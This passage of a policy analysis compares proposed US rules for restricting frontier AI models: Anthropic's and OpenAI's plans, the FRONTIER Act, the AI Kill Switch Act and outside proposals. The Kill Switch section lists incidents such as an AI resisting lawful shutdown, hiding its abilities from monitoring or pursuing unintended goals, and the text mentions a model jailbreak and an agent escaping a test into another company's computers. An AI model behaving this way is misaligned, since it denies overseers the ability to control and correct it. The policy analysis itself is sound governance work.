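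Anthropic (2026) published *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* on 10 June, two days before the order against its own models. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that automates research in ways that increase the other three. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator.

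The company is less definite about who should be able to block a model, and offers options that legislators can combine. A government agency could act on any of four findings:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's or evaluator's own assessment finds a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

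The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it had corrected the fault or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. In one version, officials could act only on these findings and not on their own assessment of the danger. That would have protected Anthropic in June, because Amazon's report alone would not have been enough. It would also have left officials waiting for an evaluator even if the danger had been real. Another version handles this better by letting officials impose a provisional restriction in an emergency, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic does not propose a length for that period.

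Amodei was blunter in an essay the same day, writing that the release of models that do not meet high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* addressed the speed of development and called for evaluators embedded in the laboratories, coordination between companies, and international cooperation. On 30 November he announced the delay in training Anthropic's next model. These later steps rely mainly on what developers agree to do and do not settle which official may stop a release or on what evidence.

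### Does the plan suit Anthropic?

Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had already accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company gets the government to regulate in its interest.

The plan would probably burden Anthropic less than its rivals. Anthropic's safety framework scored highest in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, so the company has less to change. It also sells access to closed models, so it could obey an order to restrict a model already in use, which a company that had published the model's weights could not do.

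Other parts of the plan go against Anthropic's interests. The thresholds exempt start-ups, the competitors a dominant company would most want to burden. Anthropic wants states to keep their powers unless Congress passes a strong federal law, and would not let compliance protect a developer from lawsuits. A power to block models is most dangerous to the company that first reaches a new capability, which in the spring of 2026 was Anthropic. The charge is a good reason to check the thresholds and the choice of evaluators closely, but it does not show that a power to block dangerous models is a bad idea.

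### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's own blueprint, published on 2 June, would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before the public release of the most capable models, but only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them.

Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this would make the requirement weakest when the government was busiest. She suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

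This proposal also serves OpenAI's interests, since the company could launch a model against the testers' advice. It would remain liable for severe harm, but a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns of a gap if Congress overrides the state laws before the federal tests exist. She adds that the blueprint does not define "severe risk", a term on which several of its duties depend.

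### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act for public comment. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft would freeze state AI laws for three years and place binding duties on large frontier developers, defined partly by annual revenue above $500 million. The duties included third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) noted that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft.

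Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill separates ordinary releases from emergencies. For an ordinary release, a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it by launch day. Larger developers must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. The very largest must retain a licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months. Heron's developer would have to do much of this, but it would not need permission to launch.

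In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several listed causes, such as help with a weapon or an attack without human oversight. The procedure has four steps:

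1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts for up to 45 days. He must first give the developer a chance to respond and repair the fault, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the department has 30 days from the request to decide. It must show the developer all the information it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order.
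3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, which lasts for 90 days, with a written account of the facts and reasons.
4. He can renew the final order for further periods of up to 90 days, each time with a new finding.

Each order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The developer can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

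If this bill had been law in June, Lutnick could still have removed Fable 5 within hours, but he would have had to give Anthropic his preliminary reasons and an exit condition. He would also have had to publish his reasons for lifting the order, although the bill does not require him to publish a provisional order. The bill would have done much less to improve independent review. Except on constitutional grounds, no court can review a provisional order until a final order replaces it, and the suspension lasted less than three weeks. The hearing officer would also have worked for Lutnick.

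It is less certain that the evidence would have met the bill's test. Anthropic argued that eight other models could write the same attack code. The bill excludes publicly available information, but only if people can get it from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind. Another clause requires the model's help with a weapon to be "not publicly available", which might favour Anthropic. A court would have to reconcile the two clauses.

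### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on the same day. The bill would require large providers to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, order a shutdown or a milder measure after a "covered incident".

Such an incident could be a system resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitoring, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The power could not have covered the Fable 5 jailbreak, because Amazon's report described what researchers had obtained, not an incident of this kind.

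The bill might not cover an agent that escapes from a test either. It excludes incidents in "structured testing", so lawyers could repeat the dispute over whether the EU AI Act applies to the break-in at Hugging Face. The government could reasonably reply that the bill describes red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an agent inside another company's computers has left that environment.

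A provider would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The provider could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, which is earlier than the FRONTIER Act would allow. But Lieu's bill sets no expiry date for the order and does not require the Secretary to state what would end it. A provider that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

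The two bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to that procedure. Lieu's bill does not refer to it, so Congress would have to amend one of the bills if it wanted both.

### Safeguards from outside Congress

The Center for American Progress proposes that any temporary power to restrict AI models should come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override restrictions. It wants these safeguards to apply whichever law officials use, and to cover open models. This breadth is useful because officials could otherwise avoid the safeguards in one law by using another.

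De Mooy proposes five tests for the existing federal framework: which models it covers, how long a review can last, who gets access, how a developer can challenge a decision, and what the public learns. She would limit each review to a short list of outcomes, ranging from permission to restriction under a named legal power, and require written reasons for whichever it reaches.

Her proposal allows release by default when time runs out, as OpenAI's blueprint does, but it would also let officials continue a restriction if they named a legal power and explained their grounds. This is safer than OpenAI's version, although a government with too few testers might have no evidence to cite.

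### The proposals on seven questions

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | De Mooy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models caught | Above 10²⁵ operations, from large developers | The most capable; threshold not set | Those above a published screen |
| What testers look for | Biological and cyber risks, loss of control, automated research | Severe risks and strength of safeguards | Dangerous capabilities and changes after training |
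| Time limit | Not set | Set by Congress; release if missed | Published maximum; release by default |
| Access meanwhile | No rule for customers | Developer may share with testing partners | Published criteria for selection |
| Reasons | Public reports with redactions | Developer publishes findings | Written, with narrow redactions |
| Appeal | Fast court review, as an option | Not needed, since CAISI cannot block | To another government authority |
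| How a restriction ends | Developer corrects the violation | No power to restrict | By a path stated in the decision |

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act deal with tests, access and evidence mainly at the point where officials restrict a model:

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Center for American Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models caught | Above 10²⁶ operations | Over $100 million in computing cost, from large providers | Frontier models, including open ones |
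| Grounds for restriction | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has occurred | Left to Congress |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | None | Temporary; length not set |
| Access meanwhile | Order can apply to chosen groups or uses | Order can apply to chosen accounts | Not specified |
| Reasons | To developer and Congress; final orders public | Report to Congress | Mandatory disclosure |
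| Appeal | Hearing, then court after a final order | Secretary, or appeals court within 60 days | Courts, perhaps Congress |
| How a restriction ends | Criteria stated in the order | Not specified | Not specified |

### Opposition to both approaches

Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer object both to an approval agency and to orders like Lutnick's. In *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, the essay with their warning about slow-walked models, they note that they opposed a White House adviser's call for an agency that would license frontier models. They consider the June order worse because a drug company can at least foresee the FDA's red tape. Every AI model, like all earlier software, will have flaws that need patching, so officials who can withdraw a model for an unexplained flaw can withdraw any model.

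They also suspect that the order may help Anthropic. It set a precedent for the government blocking a model, and they predict that Anthropic will offer licensing before release as the more orderly replacement. This partly fits Anthropic's published plan, which calls for a way to block unsafe models. But under that plan the agency mostly acts when reports are missing or damning, and a developer that has met its duties does not have to wait for a licence.

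Chilson and Thierer want Congress to pass a balanced law with clear standards and transparent procedures, under civilian control. The FRONTIER Act meets some of these wishes, since it requires no approval before launch and gives the emergency power to a civilian department. They would probably still object to how broad that power is. They do not say what officials should do if a model already on sale turns out to be seriously dangerous, which any law on the subject would have to specify.

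### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September changes little about who may stop a release. The companies that signed it promised internal controls, external auditors and independent board committees to check their compliance. The accord is voluntary, and nothing in the published accounts indicates that it gives developers a review deadline, a right of appeal or protection from another export-control letter.

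It may still help, because auditors who start work now will gain experience that a later law could use. A company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it also takes a legal risk, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive their customers.

Experience in other industries gives little reason to rely on promises alone. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) drew on seven American compliance systems in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Of its options for AI, it rated voluntary collaboration lowest for both security and likely compliance, because companies would choose their own practices. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, and they concern protecting models from theft and misuse, not decisions about release. But a voluntary accord on releases has the same weakness, since a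 company under commercial pressure can interpret its promise loosely or leave.

### Published criteria with a short emergency power

Critics with quite different politics have proposed similar designs. Officials would publish the criteria for ordinary releases and keep the power to act immediately in an emergency. Emergency action would be temporary and require written reasons. The FRONTIER Act is the most complete version of this design, and its text shows where the design could fail.

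A 45-day provisional order, a 90-day final order and three 90-day renewals could keep a model off the market for 405 days. The model would probably be obsolete by then, so the temporary orders would have had the effect of a permanent ban. The Secretary would have to make a new finding each time, but he would be reviewing his own earlier decision.

Emergency powers have often lasted a long time. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it 45 years later. Letting Congress vote to end a restriction may not help much, because the president can veto the resolution. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. The kind of override the Center for American Progress suggests would be stronger if a restriction ended unless Congress voted to continue it. But Congress may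 be too slow to decide about one model, so a judge is more practical. Anthropic's option, under which a provisional measure ends unless a court upholds it, would prevent officials from renewing an order indefinitely on their own.

Officials could avoid the FRONTIER Act's procedure by using another law. The Act forbids them to bypass the procedure only if they act wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's formal reason in June was that foreign military-intelligence services might obtain the models. A future Secretary could give the same reason, argue that the Act did not apply and send another export-control letter. The developer could sue, claiming that the real reason was catastrophic risk, but it would need evidence of officials' motives. Congress could close this gap by requiring the same reasons, time limits and exit conditions for any order that removes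 a model from general use.

Before making the finding for a final order, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods he has published, but the bill does not require him to publish any. A Secretary who kept his methods private could therefore skip the assessment. A duty to publish at least the type of evidence and the comparison required would remove this incentive for secrecy.

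Mitch and colleagues found that compliance systems work less well when the responsible body lacks authority, resources or expertise. For example, it may have too few testers. Suppose five laboratories each submit four models a year, and each review keeps one team busy for 30 days. Two teams can complete about 24 reviews a year, which is enough for all 20 models if submissions are spread evenly. But if all five laboratories submit a model in the same month, the teams can review only two in time. Under OpenAI's default, the other three could go on sale without a completed government evaluation.

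According to Khan, the Obernolte-Trahan draft implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times what the centre has now. She thinks pay for scarce experts would limit the centre more than computing power would. She adds that, with so few laboratories, government testers might be quicker to set up than a private industry of certified evaluators.

The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to hire a private evaluator, but only after the government has licensed the first one, so the duty never starts if no organisation qualifies. Developers would also choose their own evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in the most serious cases.

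**Outdated criteria.** The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it. If algorithmic progress continues at the estimated rate, a developer could match Heron with no more than 10²⁶ operations after about a year. The emergency power would not apply to that model, and neither would the clause that limits officials to this procedure. Officials could restrict this equally dangerous model only under older laws, such as the export controls they used in June.

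The AI Kill Switch Act has a related problem, because its threshold is a computing cost of $100 million. If the price of computing halves, $100 million buys twice as many operations, and a more capable model falls below the threshold. But the bill also requires officials to update the definition every year, so they can correct this. Anthropic also proposes an annual review and would add a capability threshold later.

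A short expiry date for the criteria would force officials to revise them, but could leave no rules in force if they missed the date. It would be safer to keep the old criteria until new ones replaced them, and to let officials add a newly discovered danger at once if they published their reasons and set a deadline for public comment. In the invented example, regular updates were worthwhile as long as they cost less than the mistakes they prevented. Whether that holds for real models depends largely on how many capable testers the government can hire.
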